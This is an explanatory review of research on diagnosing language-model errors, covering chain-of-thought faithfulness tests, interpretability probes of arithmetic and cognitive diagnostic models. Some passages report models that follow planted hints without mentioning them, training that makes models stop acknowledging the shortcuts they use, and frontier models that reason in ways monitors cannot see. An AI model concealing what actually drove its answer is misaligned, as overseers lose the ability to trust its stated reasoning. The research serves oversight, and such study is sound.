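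Training a model specifically to find consequential steps helped, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, and only 8% to 16% when it was right. Part of this gap may exist because wrong answers from these models often first appeared in the last step, with nothing earlier leading to them, so picking the last step was often correct. The result still helps somewhat with diagnosing errors, since the decisive step is easier to find in traces that end in a wrong answer.

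A line can be needed without being important in this sense, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer depends on 0.99 × 0.09 and the model always computes it at some point, that line scores zero, because cutting the trace before it changes nothing. Every continuation computes the product again.

The same point weakens one of their conclusions. With thinking switched on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. This shows that the model would reliably reach the answer on those problems. Du and colleagues take it to mean that the model had effectively solved them before it began to write, but the continuations contain plenty of reasoning, so the model may have solved the problems while writing them.

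They also combined their measure with a planted hint. The model judged 100 stories in which the author had behaved badly, with or without a cue suggesting that the author had done nothing wrong. Without the cue, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step, but with it only 15% did. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, so the verdict was largely fixed before the reasoning started. Even a trace that mentions such a cue can consist of steps that don't affect the answer.

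### Following the information

Hints and inserted errors test different links between the prompt, the trace and the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put these links in one framework. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt determines the answer should pass through the trace, so that P affects C and C affects A. A shortcut straight from P to A makes the trace misleading. They set three requirements:

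- **Sufficiency:** The trace contains enough to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A reader who is certain of the answer after seeing the trace has an entropy of 0, and one torn evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.
- **Completeness:** Once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates this.
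- **Necessity:** The answer depends causally on the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer.

A derivation written to fit a memorized answer of 9.2% is sufficient for that answer, because a reader could get 9.2% from it. But it isn't necessary, because the model would have answered 9.2% without it. Reading the derivation can't show this, so testing for necessity requires an intervention.

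Jia and colleagues measured these properties without designing a new hint for every task. They hid either the prompt or the trace from the model as it produced its answer, and recorded how far its probabilities shifted. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token, and used the trace's share of the total sensitivity as a measure of necessity.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure based on hiding the trace gave the opposite ranking, and they call it unreliable on its own.

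This is weak evidence for the measures that passed, because with only two models to rank, a worthless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. The other measure's failure may not be entirely due to a flaw in the measure. Acknowledging a hint is a matter of completeness, and according to the paper, a trace can be complete without being necessary. The sensitivity measure also adds up over tokens, so a long trace may score well just because it is long.

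When a developer rewards only right answers, a model can learn to use a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained a model on ordinary maths problems and then tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. Under a modified procedure, in which only the written reasoning directly shaped what the model learned, it followed wrong hints about as often but kept acknowledging them. Its accuracy without hints was no worse.

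### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found cases in which a model's trace was entirely correct but its answer contradicted it. This differs from the concern discussed so far, that a model's real reasoning was worse than its trace.

The problems use logical operators, some with invented names, and the prompt defines each operator in a table. ZENT, for example, gives True when its two inputs differ, exactly like the standard operator XOR. The model then applies an operator repeatedly along a chain of true and false values.

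On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, the written reasoning applied the operator correctly seven times and reached True, but the final answer was False. A second batch of 300 problems produced 34 errors of the same kind.

These are unusually clear reporting faults. No user was pushing back, unlike in the earlier case of a model that reasoned its way to C and answered D. When the researchers pasted each trace into a new conversation and asked for the result of the last step, Claude read it correctly every time. Telling the model to explicitly look up each row of the table removed all the errors in the second batch.

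It's unclear why this happened. The errors nearly vanished at eight operations, which is odd if length was the problem. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model switches to a more careful approach on longer chains, but they didn't test this. They also conclude from chains of five operations that unfamiliar names make no difference, but at seven operations Claude made ten errors with ZENT and none with XOR, the same operator under its familiar name.

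The study describes these traces as both correct and faithful. They are correct, but an answer that contradicts the trace can't have come from the trace alone. Every error was a False that should have been True, so some bias towards False seems to have overridden the working. By the standard of necessity, the final answer in these cases didn't follow the trace.

The diagnosis is still simple, because Claude had the method, used it correctly in its written reasoning, and reported the wrong result. Even without the traces, rerunning the problems would have helped, since fewer than half of the original 31 errors recurred when the researchers did so with randomness set to zero.

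### When the model can't manage without the trace

A reader commenting on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* quickly objected to the low scores on hint tests, pointing out that a planted hint is simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. Hard reasoning is different because the model has to write down intermediate results to make progress.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this objection. METR chose maths problems that a model got wrong ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be decoded, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue. METR also measured whether the model could decode each clue without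 any written reasoning.

Among 21,272 traces where the model couldn't decode the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue. This result isn't directly comparable with the 25% from the earlier hint test, because that test counted a trace as faithful only if it acknowledged the hint. By that strict standard, the models in METR's study weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR's relaxed standard also accepts a trace that shows every major step but misrepresents where the information came from. In one illustration, the model works through 8 × 2 + 7 correctly while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream.

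The relaxed standard is enough to find an execution slip, because an evaluator can check the arithmetic in the trace. It helps less with a condition fault. To diagnose the error in the clinic patient example, the evaluator needs to know why the model used the 1% rate, and a trace with correct arithmetic can still contain a false explanation of that choice.

METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and it worried that the prompt might make them mention the clues more often. But the general pattern agrees with the other evidence. In Jia and Mu's study, inserted errors did more damage on harder tasks. Du and colleagues found consequential steps in nearly all traces for the hardest competition problems, but in far fewer traces for easy ones.

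In a hard analysis, the long calculations in a trace probably helped produce the answer, since the model couldn't have done them without writing them out. The trace is less reliable for the short decisions between them, such as choosing a formula or accepting a disease rate, because a model could easily make those without writing down the reason. Unfortunately, readers need to know how the model made those decisions to tell a missing method from a misapplied one.

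Which problems count as hard also depends on the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

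An evaluator should ask the model being tested the same question with written working switched off. If the model reliably fails without it, the working probably contributed to the answer. If the model still succeeds, the working may be accurate, but the model didn't need it, so the evaluator has little reason to think its steps caused the answer.

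## Looking inside the model for the method

A model may choose a formula or accept a disease rate without writing down why. The choice still has to happen somewhere in its calculations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Most companies don't give outsiders this kind of access to their best models, so most of the research uses open models that anyone can download.

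### What researchers can examine

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer reads a long list of numbers and adds to it. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Researchers have three main ways to study them:

- **Probes:** A probe is a small program that learns to read one fact from the activations, such as the first digit of a sum.
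- **Interventions:** The researcher changes some activations while the model runs and watches the output. Patching copies activations from one run into another, ablation sets some of them to zero, and steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, that pushes the model towards some behaviour.
- **Attribution graphs:** These graphs trace which internal features led to an output. A feature is a pattern of activations that matches something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6".

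Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the current form of attribution graph. To get readable features, researchers replace parts of the model with substitutes trained to imitate those parts. The graph therefore describes a close copy of the model, which may differ from the original in places.

### Present, used or carried out

Suppose a model answers 9.2% for the clinic patient, although 30% of the clinic's patients have the disease. A probe would very probably find the 30% in the activations because the number is in the question, but that would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher could patch in activations from a version of the question where the rate is 50%. If the answer stays at 9.2%, the model is probably ignoring the clinic's rate. A model that uses the right rate could still combine it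 with the other figures incorrectly, so a researcher would need to trace every step to show that the model carries out Bayes' rule.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that is present in a model but not used. Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that Llama's activations for the months lie on a circle, which suggested that it answers by moving halfway round. But the probes found no such circle at the point where the model combines "August" with "six".

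The evidence for this comes from patching. When the researchers copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. (Oddly, it sometimes answered 114.)

The same technique can diagnose wrong answers. Llama got the month wrong when asked which month comes twenty months after October, but patching showed that it had correctly computed 10 + 20 = 30. Across the months questions it answered wrongly, the correct sum turned up in 63% of interventions. So in many of these failures, the model added correctly but made a mistake when it converted the sum into a month.

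It is less clear whether that counts as an execution slip. Llama answered 82% of the months questions correctly when the gap was a year or less, so it can often do the conversion. But it couldn't do remainder arithmetic with 12 when asked directly, so it may have no general method for that step.

### Correct digits behind wrong sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, represents the right answer internally even when it gives a wrong one. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes to read the first digit of the correct total from its internal activations. In the later layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time. The model answered only half of the sums correctly, so the probes must have found the correct digit for at least 80% of the sums it got wrong, even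 if they were right on all the others.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, which a flexible enough probe could learn to do because the activations also contain the two original numbers. They tested an early layer, where probes could already read nearly every digit of those numbers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the total there too, but they succeeded only much deeper in the model. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information, which the model fails to turn into the right output, than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

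Probes could also predict errors with over 90% accuracy by comparing the digit the model was about to write with the correct one. Their accuracy stayed above 80% when the sums were part of written solutions to word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and introduced no errors into the right ones. This modest gain suggests that finding the right digit in the activations is much easier than getting the model to write it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) similarly argues that language models compute arithmetic but fail to validate it.

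If a model represents the correct digit internally but gives the wrong sum, that suggests it made a mistake in carrying out a method rather than lacking one. An evaluator can often get similar evidence with less work by asking the model for the sum ten times.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

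1. An approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
2. An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The explanation was clearly unfaithful, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a valid method for adding.

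In fact, the two paths can form a perfectly sound method. Call the true sum S and the estimate E. If the exact path gets the last digit right, the only candidates are S and numbers that differ from it by a multiple of 10. The candidate nearest to the estimate is the right one whenever

$$|E - S| < 5$$

Here the estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, so the answer is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the estimate determines whether the tens digit is 8 or 9.

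The method works only if the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum, which gets harder as the numbers grow. For two-digit numbers, a model can memorise enough rough sums to stay within that range. For two seven-digit numbers, an estimate that good would already be almost the whole answer. These two paths are therefore not a general procedure for adding numbers of any length.

The model evidently uses the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings, so the exact path isn't just a memorised answer to one question. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer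 changed to 1998.

### An algorithm or a bag of shortcuts?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, would class all this as shortcuts. They studied four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the arithmetic. A neuron here is a single unit in the part of a layer that does much of the calculating. Most of the important neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron became active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a little more likely. The combined effect of many such neurons is to produce the answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

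They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, these neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support than when it got one right. A shortage of shortcuts didn't cause the errors, because the sums it got wrong had more of these neurons associated with them.

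Feucht and colleagues describe something more orderly in Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where several of them work, explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles. Each circle records the remainder after division by a different number. The number 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5 and at 7 on the circle for 10. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately:

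| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on that circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Larger circles, up to 100, settle that the answer is 14 and not 4 or 24.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of this to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. The researchers also moved the model's sum to a new value by steering along the circles, but they had to scale the circles up tenfold, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

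Other researchers have found similar circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating it like the hand of a clock. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports related repeating patterns in two models. One of them, GPT-J, is also among the four models in the "bag of heuristics" study.

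Much of the disagreement is probably about how to describe the mechanism. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a shortcut on its own, but like part of a circle when viewed with its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues accept the repeating patterns but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Where the mechanism stops working matters more than how we describe it for deciding whether a model has a method.

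A model that writes a sum from left to right must account for carries before it reaches the digits that produce them. According to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, models do this by looking only one digit ahead. In 148 + 254, the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units are two digits ahead, so the model can't determine which digit to write. Baeumel and colleagues find that the shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more.

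*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny model from an earlier study that had a similar weakness. The model could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry passes through several digits. An evaluator testing with random sums could easily have missed this failure, but someone who knew how the model did addition could have predicted it.

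### Having a method and knowing when to use it

Most studies of arithmetic examine how a model calculates. Venhoff and colleagues ask whether a model that reasons badly lacks the necessary skills or just doesn't use them at the right time, which is closer to the clinic patient's problem.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine pairs of models. Each pair has a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a thinking model, which developers made from it by further training. They sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning move, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, and trained a steering vector for each kind. Then they built a hybrid:

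1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the thinking model's activations and picks the kind of move it is making.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that move to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

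$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The tests are school word problems (GSM8K) and two sets of competition problems:

| Thinking model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
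| R1-Distill-32B | Copying a stronger model's traces | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

In the first row, steering raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%, while altering only about 12% of the tokens. Average recovery across all four pairs trained by reinforcement learning was 76%. The published average for copying, or distillation, is 11%, but this matches the table of results only if QwQ is included. Without QwQ, the average is about 8%.

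Control tests on two of the reinforcement learning pairs suggest that the kind of move matters. Full steering recovered about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K. Choosing the moves at random lowered this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. If so, many of a base model's failures are like condition faults, because the model can make the right move but doesn't make it when needed. Their conclusion fits the experiments on atmospheric formulas, where rewards alone rarely taught a model a formula it had never produced, but worked examples often did.

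The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, though. The hybrid uses the thinking model at every token, so it has a signal wherever the base model may be about to go wrong. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors can't carry enough information to give away the answers. But a choice among 15 moves carries up to 3.9 bits, so steering 50 tokens could convey nearly 200 bits, and a four-digit answer needs only about 13. The hybrid probably doesn't pass along answers this way, since the same vectors are used for every problem, but the amount of information doesn't rule it out.

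A successful steering vector may supply part of a skill as well as trigger it, because the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model's predictions match the thinking model's. Low recovery is just as hard to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean the distilled models learned new skills, or that the method failed to find good vectors for old ones.

These moves, such as checking the last result, are also very general. A base model could have all of them and still not know Bayes' rule, which it would need to combine a disease rate with a false-positive rate.

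Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one reasoning move, backtracking, in which a model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled thinking model made from it, and recorded the activations shortly before each backtrack. They derived a vector from the base model's activations alone, and it made the thinking model backtrack more. Neither this vector nor the corresponding one from the thinking model made the base model backtrack more.

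The base model contained something that the thinking model later used for backtracking, but the base model couldn't yet use it that way. By the standard of a fair test, it lacked the skill and had only an ingredient of it. This result agrees with the hybrid experiment, where the same pair of models recovered almost nothing.

The vector is far from a complete explanation of backtracking. It was often present when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so it makes a poor probe. Random noise also made the thinking model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though the vector had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues studied only one thinking model and present the result mainly as proof that such ingredients can exist.

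### Spotting a faulty step from the inside

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to judge each reasoning step from the model's internal activity, rather than from the written text that a step verifier uses. They built an attribution graph for every step by Llama 3.1 8B and summarised its structure with measures such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these measures to tell correct steps from wrong ones.

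| Task | Wrong step ranked as more suspicious than a correct one | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% |
| True-or-false logic | 76% | 59% |
| School word problems | 70% | 63% |

Guessing would score 50%, so 70% shows that the graphs contain information about errors, but it isn't good enough for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the word problems, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones too. It also transferred badly, scoring 57% on word problems after training on arithmetic alone. It seems to learn what errors look like in one kind of task rather than what errors have in common. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computing for everyday verification.

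The researchers did use a graph to repair an error. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and then reached the right answer, 147.

This is good evidence that the multiplication feature caused the wrong step. It's weaker evidence that the model had already learned the correct order, because adding 7 was the only operation left once multiplication was blocked.

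*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attempt to detect unfaithful traces. Its method, VERITAS, translates the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. A classifier then tracks how these words change across the layers and over the course of the trace. VERITAS scored about 0.74 on average across five sets of traces, where guessing would score 0.5. Language models that judged only the text scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

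But most of the activations come from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. Wang and colleagues fed traces from various models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. For most traces, the method therefore measures how another model processes the text. This can help find suspicious traces, but it can't reveal what the original model computed.

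The best results, 0.85 and 0.88, came from traces in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In that set, a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, which a reader can find in the text.

### Beyond small models and sums

Most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the tasks were simple arithmetic. A real analysis involves many more steps, and current frontier models are much larger and may work differently.

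A few attempts in Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to a real analysis. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model has to name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active even though the question never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. So the model had represented the diagnosis internally and used it to choose which symptom to ask about.

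In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a heart attack. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, as the method requires.

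## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

None of the tests described so far rules out every rival explanation, so an evaluator has to combine several results and decide how much weight to give each. Education researchers have worked on a very similar problem for about fifty years, because they also have to infer what a pupil can do from a page of answers.

### Systematic errors in children's arithmetic

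Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who followed a wrong rule for addition, though his teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried, dropped the other digit and carried nothing. For 87 + 93, where the columns come to 10 and 17, he wrote 1 twice and got 11. For 923 + 481, he got 114.

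The same rule caused an error in a word problem that required adding 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles. The boy correctly chose to add them, but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

Brown and Burton called such a faulty rule a bug, like an error in a computer program, and they and others wrote software to look for bugs in children's subtraction. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) said that a child has a bug only if it predicts which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer, across a whole test. Random slips would very rarely meet this standard. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reported that researchers had found 76 different subtraction bugs this way.

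One subtraction bug shows how children can learn a wrong rule from correct examples. To work out 365 − 109, a child has to borrow from the 6, which gives 256. Some children always borrow from the leftmost column, so they take 1 from the 3 and get 166. VanLehn points out that the children's textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost one. Both rules give the right answer there, so a test of only two-column problems can't distinguish them.

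Bugs are also less stable than the name suggests. VanLehn prints one child's test in which borrowing went wrong in two different ways and was correct in between. VanLehn attributes this to a gap in the child's procedure. The child got stuck at the same point each time and improvised a different way past it. So varied errors don't always mean careless slips. A language model that lacks a method might also improvise differently on each try, and an evaluator who saw several different wrong answers could easily mistake the gap for carelessness.

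Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Young and O'Shea (1981) also explained many of the same errors more simply, mostly by deleting rules from a correct procedure or adding rules from other arithmetic tasks. Their version covered about two thirds of the errors in over 1,500 subtractions, excluding mistakes in basic number facts. A bug that reproduces a child's answers therefore describes the errors well, but it may not match what the child was thinking.

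### Slip rates and guess rates

Brown and Burton's programs looked for specific wrong rules. A later statistical model called DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") only asks which skills a solver has. It needs a map, called a Q-matrix, of the skills that each question requires. Let $S_{jk}$ be 1 if solver j has skill k and 0 if not, and let $Q_{ik}$ be 1 if question i needs that skill. Then

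$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k S_{jk}^{\,Q_{ik}}$$

is 1 if the solver has every skill the question needs, and 0 if even one is missing. The chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_i & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 1 \\ g_i & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the slip rate, the chance that someone with all the skills gets the question wrong, and $g_i$ is the guess rate, the chance that someone without them gets it right.

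Suppose a question has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. A right answer is then 4.5 times as likely from a solver with the required skills as from one without them (0.9/0.2), and a wrong answer is 8 times as likely from a solver without them (0.8/0.1). If errors are independent, three wrong answers to three such questions favour a missing skill by 8³, or 512 to 1.

The slip rate covers every error made despite having the skills, so a misread figure counts the same as a misplaced decimal point. A condition fault also counts as a slip, unless the map lists choosing the right method as a separate skill.

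Le, Nissen and colleagues (2025), in *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories*, fitted DINA to the answers of 19,889 physics students on three standard tests. On one test, the estimated accuracy of classifying students was 94% for vectors, based on five questions, but only 63% for algebra, based on two. Nobody knows which students really had each skill, so these accuracies were calculated from the fitted model and depend on its assumptions. DINA fitted two of the tests well and the third rather badly.

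Ma, Ushakova and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Dynamic Cognitive Diagnosis in Digital Learning Environments* that a wrong map can seriously bias the diagnosis. Le and colleagues had physics teachers draw up their map. A statistical check then flagged 26 of its 306 entries, and the teachers changed half of those. When Ma and colleagues estimated a map from the data instead, they required at least three questions for every skill.

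### Skill profiles of language models

Researchers have started to use these tools on language models. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 210 questions covering 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, and analysed the results with a method inspired by DINA. Doubao and Gemini had similar overall scores on an existing financial benchmark, but Doubao did better on Chinese regulations and Gemini did better on topics like leases and debt restructuring. The profiles are more useful than the totals, but there were only three questions per concept, so a model that can answer half of all questions about leases would get all three right one time in eight.

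Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, show how much a diagnosis can depend on the map. They gave seven open models eight kinds of task, including recommending films and judging causes, and analysed the same answers in several ways. A DINA-style map could explain poor film recommendations only by lowering a model's score for social reasoning. When another map added world knowledge as a skill behind both tasks, the models' social reasoning scores rose sharply. A developer who used the original map might have trained the models in social reasoning when they needed more facts.

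Jo and Wilson therefore argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability, meaning what they take an ability to be and how it produces answers. Even evaluators who use a plain average rely on such a theory, because they assume that every question is equally informative and every error is random noise around a true score. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, accounts for how hard each question is, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability scores. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in a short card recording what a higher score means, which skills the tasks need, what they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under another theory.

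An average benchmark score works well enough for developers who need to compare versions quickly. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but object that people also cite the same scores as evidence of what a model can do. They are clearly right, at least about diagnosis, because an average can't show why a model failed until someone specifies what results each possible cause would produce.

### Ten answers and two explanations

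Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten questions about radiative forcing from carbon dioxide. Six involve small increases in carbon dioxide, where the familiar linear formula is accurate enough, and four involve large increases, where only the logarithmic formula works. The model gets the first six right and the other four wrong.

The evaluator wants to compare two explanations, with these chances of a right answer:

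| Hypothesis | Small increase | Large increase |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** has the full method but is careless | 80% | 80% |
| **B:** uses the linear formula as a shortcut every time | 95% | 5% |

The chance of exactly six right answers out of ten is 8.8% under A and 63.9% under B, so the score alone favours B by only about 7 to 1. An evaluator who began by thinking A ten times as likely as B would still lean slightly towards A.

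Now take account of which answers were right:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid B)}{P(\text{pattern} \mid A)} = \frac{0.95^6 \times 0.95^4}{0.8^6 \times 0.2^4} = \frac{0.5987}{0.000419} \approx 1{,}430$$

The same evaluator would now favour B by 143 to 1. The pattern is much more informative because there are 210 ways to get six questions right out of ten, and a careless model is equally likely to produce any of them. When a model that always uses the linear formula scores six, it will produce this pattern about 94% of the time.

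The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 80%. A constant success rate of 60% fits these answers best, and even at that rate, B is ahead by about 500 to 1.

The values of the wrong answers are also evidence, as they were for Brown and VanLehn. If all four wrong answers match the linear formula, and a careless slip would match it only one time in ten, the odds for B rise by another factor of 10,000. The evaluator should not take the resulting odds of 14 million to 1 literally, and by that point should worry much more about whether the assumptions are wrong.

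### A third explanation that fits equally well

Under hypothesis B, the model has only the linear formula. Another possibility, hypothesis C, is that it also has the logarithmic formula but fails to select it. Like B, C predicts the linear formula every time, so it gives 95% on small increases and 5% on large ones. The ten answers are therefore equally likely under B and C, and the test doesn't change the odds between them.

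B is a missing method and C is a condition fault, and the evaluator most wants to know which of the two the model has. The ten answers are strong evidence against the explanation that the model has the full method and is careless, but they provide no evidence for choosing between B and C.

In DINA's terms, a large-increase question needs two skills, having the logarithmic formula and choosing it. A solver who lacks either one has η = 0. Asking more questions about large increases won't show which skill is missing, because each question needs both. The evaluator needs a question that requires the formula but not the choice. Several earlier tests can be adapted to do this: the evaluator can ask for the formula directly, have the model list the relevant formulas before solving, or warn it that the usual formula fails. Sampling many more answers also helps, because even a few correct uses of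 the logarithmic formula would favour C.

Giving the model the logarithmic formula would help under both hypotheses, but it is still a useful control. A model that fails even when given the formula has some other problem, such as trouble with logarithms.

Success is much stronger evidence that a model has a method than failure is that it lacks one. Suppose that, after listing formulas, a model of type C would get 80% of the large increases right, and a model of type B would still get 5%. One right answer then favours C by 16 to 1, and two by 256 to 1. A wrong answer favours B by less than 5 to 1 (0.95/0.2). Even that ratio may overstate the evidence for B, because the model may know the formula but need a different prompt to recall it.

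### Choosing the next problem

A question is useful for diagnosis if the remaining hypotheses predict different answers to it. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, work this out for mistakes in school algebra. A pupil says that (−2)² is −4. The pupil may think the minus sign stays outside the power, giving −(2²), or may confuse powers with multiplication, giving −2 × 2. The pupil may also know the rule and have slipped. The next question could be any of these:

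| Next question | Correct rule | Sign stays outside | Multiplies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2)² again | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| (−2)³ | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| (−3)² | 9 | −9 | −6 |

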